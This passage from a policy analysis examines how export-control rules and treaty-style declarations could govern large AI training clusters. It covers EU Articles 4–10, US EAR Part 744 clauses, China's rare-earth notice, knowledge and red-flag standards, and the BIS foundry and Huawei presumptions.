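Both sites are well above both limits. Their combined TPP is the same because the two clusters do the same work in the same time, so the developer gains nothing by buying slower chips. Slower chips make the site easier to detect by its power use, since the H20s draw almost four times as much electricity. A chip designed to fall just below an export threshold would still add its full TPP to the site's total.

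To stay below 12 million TPP at every location, the developer would have to divide the cluster among at least 33 sites. The government could count linked sites together. A single site at the limit would need more than ten years for the same run, which suggests that 12 million is a cautious figure. Chemical plants are declared at 30 tonnes but inspected only above 200. The government could likewise set a higher limit for inspections, so that smaller operators would only have to fill in a form.

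The entry for the H20 site could follow the treaty's model closely. It would give the operator's name, the address, a main activity such as "cloud computing", the number of halls, and a range for combined TPP, perhaps 100 million to 1 billion. The government would learn that the site could complete a 10²⁶ run within months, and who to ask about it. It could also combine all the entries to estimate the country's total capacity and see where it was growing. It would not learn which models had been trained at the site, or for which customers.

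An equivalent of the treaty's types-and-quantities test could help here. If an operator declared that it rendered films but had 163,000 AI chips connected for a single job, officials would have good reason to ask more questions. They could also compare declarations with chip sales, though experience with chemicals suggests the figures would often disagree. In 2024 the OPCW examined 807 declared transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states, all large enough to require matching reports, and found discrepancies in 567 of them (70 per cent).

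A bigger difficulty is that the H20 site in this example would probably be in China, where an American or European declaration law would not apply. The chemical rule covers foreign plants because 193 states have accepted the treaty. An exporting country acting alone can require declarations from data centres on its territory and perhaps from its companies abroad, but for other sites it would need an agreement with the host government or a condition on the sale of chips.

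### Where the comparison strains

A data centre can switch from training a model to serving customers in minutes, whereas a chemical plant needs the right ingredients and equipment to change products and may leave traces that a laboratory can detect. With five days' notice, a data centre operator could finish or pause a suspicious job and be running something innocent when inspectors arrived. Inspectors might learn what had happened from logs, but under the chemical rules they would need the host government's agreement to see them, and the operator might have altered them.

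The hardware would be easier to inspect. Nobody can remove 163,000 chips and their power supply in five days without leaving obvious signs, so a visit could confirm the size of a site fairly reliably. Sites of this size are also much rarer than chemical plants. The number of visits needed to inspect 3 per cent of 4,441 factories might be enough to inspect every very large data centre, some more than once.

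It is less clear what else inspectors should look for. At a chemical plant they can check for Schedule 1 chemicals, which almost nobody may possess. Training a large AI model is usually legal, so inspectors would have no comparable forbidden item to check for. A government would first have to decide which training runs it objects to, or accept that inspections verify little more than capacity.

Data centre operators would find it harder to protect secrets than most chemical companies do. Reporting in broad ranges and managed access protect a manufacturer's recipes reasonably well, but a data centre may hold the private data of thousands of customers and model weights worth billions of dollars, which a thief could copy without removing anything. Operators would resist letting foreign inspectors near those machines. They might object even to the list itself if any other member state could request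 it, as under the treaty, because combined TPP would show how quickly each competitor was expanding. A rule limited to counting chips and measuring power would avoid the worst of these risks.

The treaty's timetable would also be too slow. A chemical plant that starts production in January and passes the limit within weeks need not be declared until the end of March the following year, almost 15 months after it opened. A data centre that opened in January could complete a 120-day training run by May, nearly 11 months before its first declaration was due. A workable rule would need to cover planned capacity and require a report before the chips are switched on.

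The compute limits would also need frequent revision. The treaty's 200-tonne limit has stayed the same since 1997, and a tonne of solvent is no more dangerous now than it was then. But as chips improve, fewer are needed to reach a given compute limit. Twelve million TPP is about 760 of NVIDIA's H100s but only 200 of its newer GB300s. Like a fixed training threshold, a fixed limit would cover more and more ordinary businesses over time, making the few sites capable of frontier training harder to pick out.

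## Which uses and users trigger a licence in EU and US rules

A government can require its own companies to get a licence before they supply a data centre abroad, even though it cannot require the operator to declare the data centre. Companies need a licence to supply unlisted chips only if an end-use or end-user clause covers the buyer or its planned use.

A single hypothetical sale can test all the clauses. A Chinese company with no military customers orders 163,000 chips with the same specifications as NVIDIA's H20. It tells the seller that it will use them at a site in China to train a general-purpose model with 10²⁶ operations. The company is not on any government blacklist, and the seller has received no letter from officials. Because the seller knows what the chips are for, any clause that doesn't cover the sale leaves it out because of the uses the clause names, not because evidence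 is missing.

### The European clauses

The current European clauses are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Article 4 requires a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have informed the exporter that it is or may be intended, even partly, for one of these purposes:

- work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, from development to storage and detection, or on missiles capable of delivering them
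- a military end use, if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that someone exported from a member state without a licence or in breach of one

An exporter who is aware of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require one when an exporter has only grounds for suspicion.

The weapons clause covers use "in connection with" the listed activities, which is broad enough to include chips for a model built to design nerve agents. It does not cover the test sale, because neither the buyer nor the seller intends the general-purpose model for weapons work, even though someone might later misuse it that way.

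The regulation's military clause covers only three end uses: building the item into goods on a member state's military list; using production, test or analytical equipment, or components for it, to develop, make or maintain such goods; and using unfinished products in a plant that makes such goods. This includes a chip in a missile's guidance system, but probably not one in a data centre where army officers analyse satellite pictures, unless the data centre is itself a military item.

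It is also doubtful whether this clause covers China. Under the regulation, an arms embargo counts only if it rests on a decision or common position of the EU Council, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The EU's embargo on China comes from a declaration that European leaders made in Madrid in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. On a literal reading, that declaration does not qualify.

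Article 5 is a separate catch-all for cyber-surveillance items, which must be specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems. It works like Article 4, but the uses that trigger a licence are internal repression and serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. General-purpose AI chips fall outside Article 5, even if a police force buys them for surveillance, because they are not specially designed for it.

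One mechanism in the article could be useful for chips. When all the member states agree that a type of transaction should need a licence, the European Commission publishes the items concerned and, where appropriate, the destinations. Other exporters then learn of a risk that officials might otherwise have mentioned to only one company.

Articles 6 and 8 apply Article 4's purposes to brokering and technical assistance. Brokering means arranging a sale between two countries outside the EU. Technical assistance includes repairs, training, advice and "any other technical service". Both articles cover only services related to listed items, although a member state may extend them to unlisted ones. Under the basic rule, a European engineer who helped the company in the test sale run its cluster would need no licence, because the chips are unlisted and the model is civilian.

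Articles 9 and 10 are the most promising for AI. Under Article 9, a member state may prohibit the export of unlisted items, or require a licence, for reasons of public security or human rights, regardless of what the exporter knows. A government could put the H20 on a national control list. It could perhaps also write a measure about frontier training, since a national list is only one form a measure under Article 9 may take.

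Article 10 lets a member state require licences for items on another member state's published control list. If the Netherlands listed a chip, for example, French officials could require a French exporter to get a licence for it by informing the exporter that the chip might be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights. Because Article 10 covers only listed items, France could not rely on a Dutch measure that described a use without listing any items. It would have to adopt its own measure under Article 9.

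So no EU-wide clause covers the test sale. It would need a licence only if the exporter's own government had acted under Article 9, or if another member state had listed the chip and officials had informed the exporter.

### The American clauses

The American clauses are in Part 744 of the EAR and apply to items "subject to the EAR". These include American goods anywhere in the world and many foreign goods made with American technology or components, so most AI chips qualify.

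| Section | Forbidden uses or users | Items covered | Test sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives, nuclear work outside international safeguards, and some fuel-cycle work | Any item subject to the EAR | Not covered |
| 744.3 | Rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km in certain countries, including China, or of any range if they are to deliver weapons of mass destruction | Any item subject to the EAR | Not covered |
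| 744.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Any item subject to the EAR | Not covered |
| 744.6 | Support by US persons for those weapons, for military intelligence and for some advanced chipmaking | Services, and goods outside the EAR | Not covered |
| 744.17 | Military uses and users in certain countries, including China | General-purpose microprocessors | Not covered |
| 744.21 | Military uses and users in China and several other countries | For China, a list that includes entry 3A991 | Not covered unless the buyer supports military uses |
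| 744.22 | Military-intelligence uses and users in China and several other countries | Any item subject to the EAR | Not covered |
| 744.23 | Supercomputers, advanced chip factories and chipmaking equipment, mainly in arms-embargoed countries | Varies by use; for supercomputers, named entries that include 3A991 | Covered as a supercomputer |

The weapons clauses, 744.2 to 744.4, cover any item, because almost any contribution to such a weapon is unwelcome. Section 744.2 includes items used "indirectly". But the clauses apply only if the exporter knows that the item will be used for the weapon. The possibility that a model might one day help a weapons designer is not enough. In guidance of May 2025, BIS warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew that a buyer would train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training can therefore trigger the existing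 clauses, but only when it serves one of those purposes.

Section 744.6 covers what people do as well as what they ship. A US person, including any American citizen or permanent resident wherever they live, needs a licence to "support" the forbidden activities. Support includes arranging a shipment of foreign goods or doing any work that the person knows may assist the activity. This rule is much broader than the EU's rule on technical assistance because it does not require a listed item, or any item at all. However, an American engineer who spent a year improving a Chinese laboratory's training software would not need a licence under this section if the model was civilian.

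Section 744.17 combines a military end-use test with a performance threshold. It covers microprocessors that perform at least 5 billion floating-point operations a second and handle 32 bits at a time. Ordinary phones now exceed that speed, so in practice whether a sale needs a licence depends on the military test. The section may not cover AI chips, since the US control list places microprocessors in paragraph a.1 of entry 3A991 and high-speed AI chips in paragraph p.

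For AI companies, section 744.21 matters more. Its definition of military end use is much broader than the European one and includes items that support or contribute to the operation, maintenance, development or production of military goods. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police and anyone whose activities are intended to support military end uses. If the company in the test sale also wrote targeting software for the Chinese army, it might be a military end user, and the seller would then need a licence even though the new model was civilian.

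It can be hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its October 2022 chip controls partly by citing China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology is meant to strengthen the armed forces. An official who takes that strategy seriously might regard almost any leading Chinese AI company as a potential military supplier. But the clause still requires some connection between the particular buyer and military work.

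Section 744.22 covers every item subject to the EAR but applies to a much smaller class of users, mainly the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of armed forces. It applies to a civilian company only if the items are intended for such a user or to support its work.

BIS can also name a company on its Entity List, usually because it considers the company a risk to national security or foreign policy. Many entries require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including unlisted chips. The requirement applies because the company is on the list, so officials need not show that it does military work or trains large models.

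A company can try to get around such a listing by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

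### The supercomputer clause

Only section 744.23 covers the test sale as it stands, but it doesn't mention AI training. BIS created the section's supercomputer clause in October 2022, along with the first controls on AI chips. The EAR defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a combined theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the volume is that of 400 computer racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet.

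The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (February 2025 text) requires a licence for certain chips and computers when the exporter knows they are for a supercomputer in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The requirement covers every stage of the supercomputer's life, from development and installation to repair, as well as components and equipment that will go into it.

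The clause names six chip entries on the American list, including 3A991, which covers chips that normally need no licence for China. An H20-type chip therefore doesn't trigger the licence requirement when a Chinese shop buys it for resale, but does if the seller knows it is for a supercomputer. The clause also names several entries for computers and encryption products, so a seller cannot avoid it by putting the chips in a server. It does not cover goods outside the named entries, such as ordinary cooling equipment.

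NVIDIA rates the H20 at 44 trillion operations a second at 32 bits. The cluster in the test sale would have this capacity:

163,000 × 44 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 7,200 petaflops

That is 36 times the 200-petaflop limit. A buyer would reach the limit with 4,546 H20s, which at 32 chips per rack would fill about 142 racks, well within the permitted volume.

Any 400 of the cluster's racks would fit within 41,600 cubic feet and provide about 560 petaflops. The complete cluster would fill about 5,100 racks and exceed that volume, so a lawyer could argue that it is not a supercomputer, but it would be absurd if a developer could escape the clause by making its machine larger. American officials have already cited supercomputer use as a reason to restrict AI chips. When they stopped H20 sales by letter in April 2025, they told NVIDIA that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

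The limit is high enough to miss the clusters used to train some important models. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800s. At 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second each, they had a total capacity of about 137 petaflops, roughly two-thirds of the limit, so a buyer with only that cluster would have been outside the clause. But a cluster of H20s just below the limit would need almost 12 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the clause does cover training at a single site on the scale of the test sale.

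Developers could try to avoid it in several ways:

- **Split the cluster.** With 36 sites, each would have just under 200 petaflops. The definition has no express rule for counting linked sites together, although a regulator might argue that they form one system.
- **Spread the racks' contents.** With 11 H20s in each rack, 400 racks would provide about 194 petaflops. The cluster would need about 14,800 racks instead of 5,100, plus longer connections between them.
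- **Redesign the chip.** AI training relies mainly on arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer, which the definition ignores. A chip with the H20's speed at 16 bits but only 1 trillion operations a second at 32 bits would give the whole cluster 163 petaflops. NVIDIA has already cut the H20's speed at 64 bits to about that level.
- **Build elsewhere.** The clause requires the supercomputer to be in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The same company could put the same unlisted chips in Malaysia without triggering it.

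Training needs some 32-bit arithmetic, so such a severe redesign would probably slow training. BIS could close that gap by measuring the installation in TPP. Multiplying either existing limit by its bit length gives 6.4 million TPP (200,000 trillion operations a second × 32, or 100,000 trillion × 64). The test cluster, at about 386 million TPP, would be about 60 times that limit, even if its chips' 32-bit arithmetic were slowed.

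BIS already uses total processing performance (TPP) in section 744.24, its November 2026 rule on data centres that supply computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster note that the section applies worldwide, but it covers only listed chips, so it does not affect the test sale.

Under the February 2025 text, BIS presumes that it will refuse supercomputer licence applications for China, although it reviews them case by case if a comparable foreign product is available without a licence. If that presumption still stands, BIS would normally refuse a licence for an unlisted chip bound for a supercomputer in China, even though the much faster H200, which is listed, has qualified for case-by-case review since January 2026.

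### China's clause on AI with military potential

In October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce named AI development as a separate use in an export rule. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) concerns rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets and in making chips. It requires foreign companies to get a Chinese permit before exporting certain magnets and related materials between countries outside China, if Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 per cent of the item's value. It also covers certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology.

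Under the notice, the ministry will in principle refuse permits for items intended for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, military use or "improving potential military capabilities". It will decide case by case on items for advanced chips and for research and development of AI "with potential military uses".

The AI clause has no performance threshold, and it does not require the developer to work for an army or intend any military use. A general-purpose model that can write software or analyse photographs has potential military uses, so the clause could cover the model in the test sale. But the notice applies to listed rare-earth items and products containing them, so it would not cover the chips merely because they were AI chips. The AI clause affects only how officials review an application that the exporter must make anyway. It is attached to a control list, whereas a true catch-all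 would make the AI use itself a reason to require a permit for unlisted goods.

China applied part of the notice immediately and planned to apply the provisions on foreign-made goods from 1 December 2025. In November 2025, after a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, it suspended the October measures for a year. According to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), the ministry extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The AI clause was therefore still suspended in early December 2026, but had not been repealed.

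The truce did not suspend all of China's end-use rules. In a separate 2024 notice, China banned exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military uses. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the notice also makes people in other countries liable if they pass on such goods from China. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban remained in force in late November 2026. The ban would not affect a civilian AI company, for much the same reason that the American military clauses do not.

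### Writing frontier training into a clause

Chemical weapons are fairly easy to describe as a forbidden use, because the law forbids even a small one. Frontier training, however, differs from ordinary training only in degree. A company may use the same chips and much of the same software to train a small translation model or one that rivals the world's best. Any clause on frontier training must therefore include a way to decide which models are too advanced.

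The obvious way to define the covered use is by a number of training operations, such as 10²⁶. Unlike a limit on each chip, this would cover slow chips as well as fast ones. But like other training thresholds, it would miss distilled models and soon go out of date.

Some weapons clauses already depend on how capable a weapon is. The American missile clause uses a range of 300 kilometres for some projects, while the EU describes missiles by function, as "capable of delivering" weapons of mass destruction. A government could also define frontier training by function, for instance as training a model that can help an amateur make a nerve agent. This would target the danger directly, but a seller would have to predict what the model could do before shipping the chips. Engineers can estimate a missile's range from its design, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only by testing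 it after training.

A government could instead name a broad activity without setting a threshold, as China did. The phrase "training general-purpose AI models" gives users no threshold to stay below and does not become outdated as chips improve, but it would also cover university groups and thousands of ordinary companies. Vague wording was workable for China because exporters already knew from the list which goods needed a permit. In a catch-all for unlisted chips, the same wording would determine whether an exporter needed a licence at all, and cautious exporters might apply for nearly every sale to an AI customer.

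Another approach is to compare the planned model with existing ones. The government could publish a short list of reference models every few months and forbid unlicensed sales for training a model meant to match or exceed them. This fits an end-use clause well because the test is what the buyer intends. Companies often tell investors and suppliers that they want to compete with the leaders. Updating the list would be simpler than estimating how much computation an equally good model will need next year.

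This approach still sets a threshold, but in ability instead of operations. Two models may rank differently in mathematics and programming, so officials would have to define "match". A developer could also claim to be aiming below that threshold, which would be hard to disprove before training, although an order for 163,000 chips would make the claim less believable. Even so, this seems the most workable of the definitions that avoid a compute figure.

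In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a different approach in its rule on remote access, which it said was meant to hinder companies from countries of concern in training advanced "Super Intelligence" models. The licence requirement depends on how much computing power the data centre supplies, rather than on proof that a customer is training such a model. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, which BIS considered harmless. BIS therefore did not have to define frontier training.

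One advantage of this method for a rule on unlisted chips is that the seller can estimate the size of an installation from the order and the buyer's existing equipment. The method also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the results. Much of that work looks like ordinary use of a finished model, so a clause limited to "training" would lead to disputes over which chips were used for training. But the method sets a fixed threshold, which a large commercial service could exceed without training anything.

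Two existing American clauses are possible models for making a threshold easier to apply. Under the missile clause, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item is for a rocket or drone in one of the specified countries but cannot determine the rocket or drone's range. Section 744.23 similarly requires a licence for certain chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology going to a factory in an arms-embargoed country when the exporter does not know whether the factory makes advanced chips. An AI clause could likewise require a licence when a seller knew that chips were for training general-purpose models but could not establish the project's size. A buyer with a small project would then have a reason to provide details.

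The part of section 744.23 on advanced chip factories is another useful model. Once an exporter knows that a factory in an arms-embargoed country makes advanced chips, the licence requirement covers any item subject to the EAR for developing or making any chips there, including older types. A similar clause could cover all the computing equipment going to a data centre that does frontier training. Officials would have to identify the data centre but would not need to connect each shipment to a particular model, so a developer would gain little by claiming that the newest batch of chips was for customer service.

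Article 4's duty to notify the authorities would make imprecise wording less of a problem. If the EU added "training general-purpose AI models" to the listed purposes, exporters would not have to work out which models were at the frontier. Officials could compare each notification with current models and the buyer's other purchases, and allow the harmless sales.

Officials might receive a great many notifications, so they would probably want to exempt small orders. A minimum of 1,000 chips, for instance, would reintroduce a threshold, and buyers could split their orders to stay below it. But this threshold would only determine which sales required notification. Officials could keep it low and leave it unchanged for years, without having to decide how much computation made a model dangerous each time chips or algorithms improved.

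## Knowledge, suspicion and presumption

In the test sale, the buyer told the seller what it would do with the chips. A buyer who expected officials to refuse a licence would lie about the use or order through an intermediary, and the seller would have to judge from limited evidence, such as a delivery address or a website. An end-use clause covers such a sale only if having that evidence legally counts as knowledge.

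### What counts as knowledge in American law

Under the EAR, people know of a circumstance if they have "positive knowledge" that it exists or is substantially certain to occur, or "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. A seller disregards a fact by shipping after reading an email about a missile laboratory, and avoids one by asking a customer not to mention the final destination.

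Lawyers call such avoidance wilful blindness. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, notes that the "high probability" wording has been in the EAR since 1996. The US law against bribing foreign officials has contained it since 1988, and prosecutors use it against companies that pay bribes through agents.

It is unclear how high the probability has to be. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025) quotes one adviser, Huneke, who said the standard "isn't scientific" and that companies should be ready to defend their checks.

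The US government once tried to make the test clearer. BIS's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", and asking what a reasonable person in the seller's position would have concluded. BIS argued that the new phrase would change little, because a company that thinks a forbidden use is more likely than not already applies for a licence or drops the sale. The reasonable-person test could have mattered more, because it would have treated a careless seller as knowing whatever a reasonable one would have concluded. BIS withdrew the proposal after public comments, in a 2006 notice with the same title.

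The older definition therefore still applies, and BIS has begun to use more of it. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) reports that a July 2025 settlement with an exporter of chip-design software was based on what the company had "reason to know" as well as what it actually knew. The settlement was part of a $140 million resolution.

As Export Law Blog points out, the definition also leaves open when a company knows something, and whether it knows whatever any of its employees knows. For example, a salesperson at a large chip distributor may have visited the customer's office in Shenzhen while the compliance department has seen only the order form.

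### Awareness and suspicion in Europe

EU law has no comparable definition of "aware", the standard for an exporter's duty to notify under Article 4. Officials can require a licence when a listed use is merely possible, but that possibility alone does not oblige the exporter to notify them.

In its 2024 guidelines on exporting cyber-surveillance items, the European Commission interprets "aware" to mean that the exporter has positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so a mere risk is not enough. But it also expects exporters to find out enough to assess the risk. They should consider how a buyer could misuse the product, look into the buyer and the end user, and plan how to prevent harm.

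Those guidelines concern Article 5, which ties awareness to the exporter's "due diligence findings". Article 4, the one that matters for AI chips, lacks that phrase, so a chip exporter could argue that it has no general duty to investigate.

EU member states may require a licence when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a listed purpose. Britain did so for weapons of mass destruction while it was a member, and kept the rule after leaving. A British exporter with grounds for suspicion needs a licence unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and is satisfied that the goods are not for such weapons.

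The standards lead to different results on the same evidence:

| What the seller has | American rule | EU rule on awareness | British rule on suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's own statement of a forbidden use | Licence needed | Duty to notify | Licence needed |
| Strong but unconfirmed evidence | Licence needed if the use is highly probable | Doubtful | Licence needed unless enquiries settle the matter |
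| One unexplained oddity | No licence yet, but a duty to inquire | No duty to notify | Depends on how suspicious the oddity is |

### How red flags become knowledge

A red flag is a fact about an order that suggests a forbidden use, user or destination. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its general guidance on knowing one's customer, advises exporters to first decide whether an order raises any red flags. If it does, they should inquire; otherwise, they can generally rely on what the customer has told them.

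A red flag does not by itself establish knowledge, and an exporter who gets a satisfactory explanation can ship. But if the exporter ships without asking, or without getting a good answer, officials can cite the flag as evidence of wilful avoidance or conscious disregard and infer that the exporter knew.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11 flags for AI chips. Some concern the buyer's history, such as having received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or far more of them afterwards. Others concern identity and delivery, such as little or no online presence, a home address for an order too large for personal use, or a freight forwarder as the final recipient. Two concern data centres. One applies when the data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, and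 the other when a compute-rental company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

BIS also advised suppliers to look more closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which could provide large numbers of chips for training models on behalf of companies from countries of concern. Ten megawatts would power at most about 14,000 H100s, which could complete the 10²⁶ run from earlier sections in about seven months. The same power would run 25,000 H20s, which would need more than two years. The threshold therefore covers most sites that matter for frontier training, and many others.

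BIS wrote these flags for listed chips, but it noted in 2004 that the duty to inquire extends beyond the flags on any official list. A seller of unlisted chips therefore could not safely ignore the same facts.

Suppose that an American distributor receives an order for 20,000 unlisted chips with the H20's specifications. The buyer is a trading company in a country to which the distributor can normally ship them without a licence. The supercomputer clause would apply if the distributor knew that the chips were for a supercomputer in China, and 4,546 of them are enough for one. The distributor works through the order:

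1. **History.** The buyer was founded in 2024, so it bought nothing before October 2022. That is a flag, but plenty of honest AI companies are just as young.
2. **Identity.** The English version of its website describes a local cloud business, while the Chinese version gives a head office in Shenzhen. BIS lists such differences as a flag.
3. **Delivery.** The shipping address is a freight forwarder's warehouse. The distributor asks where the buyer will install the chips, and the buyer names a local data centre.
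4. **Infrastructure.** The distributor asks the data centre for a written statement, as BIS recommends. The operator confirms the contract but has only 3 megawatts available. At 400 watts each, the chips alone need 8 megawatts. The site could run 7,500 of them at most, which leaves at least 12,500 with no known home.
5. **Users.** The buyer will not say who will use the chips or whether those users have headquarters in China.

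How much should the distributor's estimate change? Assume, purely for illustration, that 1 in 20 orders of this kind is for a Chinese supercomputer, that a recent founding date is three times as common among those orders as among the rest, and that a large power shortfall is twenty times as common:

Starting odds: 1 to 19, or 5%

After the founding date: 3 to 19, or about 14%

After the power shortfall: 60 to 19, or about 76%

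A probability of 76 per cent is "more likely than not", but one could dispute whether it is a "high probability". The multiplication also assumes that the two facts are independent. If badly organised start-ups tend to show both, the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests.

Unlisted chips can usually go to China without a licence, so the distributor's evidence has to point to a supercomputer as well as to China. For H100s, strong evidence that they were going to China would be enough, because any sale there needs a licence. The missing 12,500 chips would be enough for two supercomputers, but the buyer might also plan to resell them in small lots. However, a buyer with an ordinary Chinese customer would have little reason to hide a lawful destination, so concealment is more suspicious with unlisted chips than with H100s.

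If the buyer still cannot explain the shortfall, the distributor should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. It would be risky to ship and later argue that the evidence pointed only to China in general.

A Chinese customer's plan to train a model would not count as knowledge of a forbidden use, but BIS's May 2025 statement on AI training made it a red flag, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

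### The foundry presumption

Under an ordinary end-use clause, the government has to prove what the seller knew. Under a presumption, officials assume a fact and the company has to show that it is false. In January 2025 BIS adopted a presumption for foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies have designed.

Until then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had relied on red flags. One applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used with AI chips. BIS gave several reasons why the red flags had not worked. Designers could lie about a chip's performance, and a foundry might be unable to check because its contract barred it from analysing the design file or because performance is hard to judge from the file. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090. A designer could also order a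 modest chip and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

The rule instead relies on facts that manufacturers can verify. If a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centres. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that, without the data-centre presumption, a company could rely on the entry's marketing test.

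A company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, Apple and Tesla. It also accepts "authorised" designers from Taiwan and certain other countries, if they have no parent company in an arms-embargoed country or Macau and agree to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS. Since April 2026 an authorised designer must also have applied for approval, and it loses its status 180 days after applying.
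- **A check by the foundry.** The foundry verifies that the finished product is below a transistor limit, normally 30 billion.
- **A check by an approved packaging company.** One of 24 companies on another BIS list verifies the transistor count.

The transistor count covers the whole package. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors. Someone could split a similar design into three pieces of 27 billion transistors, each under the limit, but the package would contain 81 billion.

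The November 2026 rule barred many designers from the two routes based on transistor counts. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that these routes had mainly served smaller designers without approved status. A designer can no longer use them if it or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or if the designer itself is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces from Korean and Taiwanese factories.

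Unless a designer in one of the five added countries qualifies as a trusted designer, its foundry now needs a licence, even for a small chip unrelated to AI. A Chinese designer can no longer overcome the presumption, because companies with headquarters or a parent in an arms-embargoed country can be neither approved nor authorised. In practice, the presumption has become a list entry for Chinese designs, based on the manufacturing process and the designer's nationality rather than the chip's performance.

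This can control chips that performance thresholds miss, such as a Chinese design with a TPP of 1,000 that a foundry makes with a 7-nanometre process. But it applies when a foundry or packaging company exports the chip, so it does not help officials find out what a buyer does with unlisted chips from an approved designer such as NVIDIA.

### Huawei's chips and a published suspicion

In May 2025 BIS applied a different presumption to AI chips made by Huawei. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes guidance that names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples of chips that were "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls".

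BIS reasoned that Chinese companies probably used American technology or software to design or produce the chips, so there was a high probability that they needed a licence. If they had none, the chips are the product of a violation. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR then forbids anyone who knows of the violation from buying, financing, storing, servicing or using the chips, inside or outside the United States.

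An ordinary data-centre operator in Malaysia would know nothing about how Huawei's supplier made the chips. By publishing its view, BIS gave such operators notice of a high probability, which is enough for knowledge under the EAR's definition. Hughes Hubbard (2025) concluded that data centres using such chips would have to stop unless the supplier confirmed BIS authorisation or they obtained it themselves. The firm expected BIS to use the "high probability" part of the definition in future enforcement.

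An operator could still rebut the presumption by producing a licence, or by showing that nobody used American technology in a way that required one. Few operators could get that evidence from Huawei. The method also depends on an earlier violation. NVIDIA makes and sells its unlisted chips lawfully, so BIS could not use the same argument to stop a developer from training on them.

### Does a knowledge test reward ignorance?

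The distributor in the example learned of the power shortfall because it asked. Its estimate rose from 14 to 76 per cent on the invented figures, and it may now lose the sale. A rival that asked nothing could claim to know only that the customer was young. The main objection to knowledge tests is that a firm that investigates acquires legal duties, while one that does not may avoid them and win the business.

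The wilful-blindness rule partly solves this problem. The rival would have seen the freight forwarder's address on the order, so it had a duty to inquire and could not defend itself by saying it never asked. But the rule helps only once a red flag has appeared, and a clever buyer could avoid raising one by using an office address, a tidy website and a data centre with ample power. A seller could also deal only through distributors that pass on nothing but quantities and payment. Officials would then have to prove that it had arranged its business that way to avoid learning more.

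Strict liability is another possible answer. BIS can impose civil penalties for many export violations without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. This works well for listed goods. A company that ships an H100 to China without a licence is liable even if it misread the data sheet. Strict liability helps much less with an end-use clause, because the licence requirement itself depends partly on what the exporter knew. If the rival did not know about the supercomputer, even in the broad American sense of knowledge, it needed no licence and committed no violation.

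The reasonable-person test in the withdrawn 2004 proposal would have made carelessness less useful as a defence. BIS also offered careful firms a safe harbour, meaning protection from enforcement over red flags that they had reported and satisfactorily resolved before shipping. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. A seller that hid relevant facts would have lost the protection. The British rule on suspicion also benefits careful exporters, because reasonable enquiries can free them from the licence requirement.

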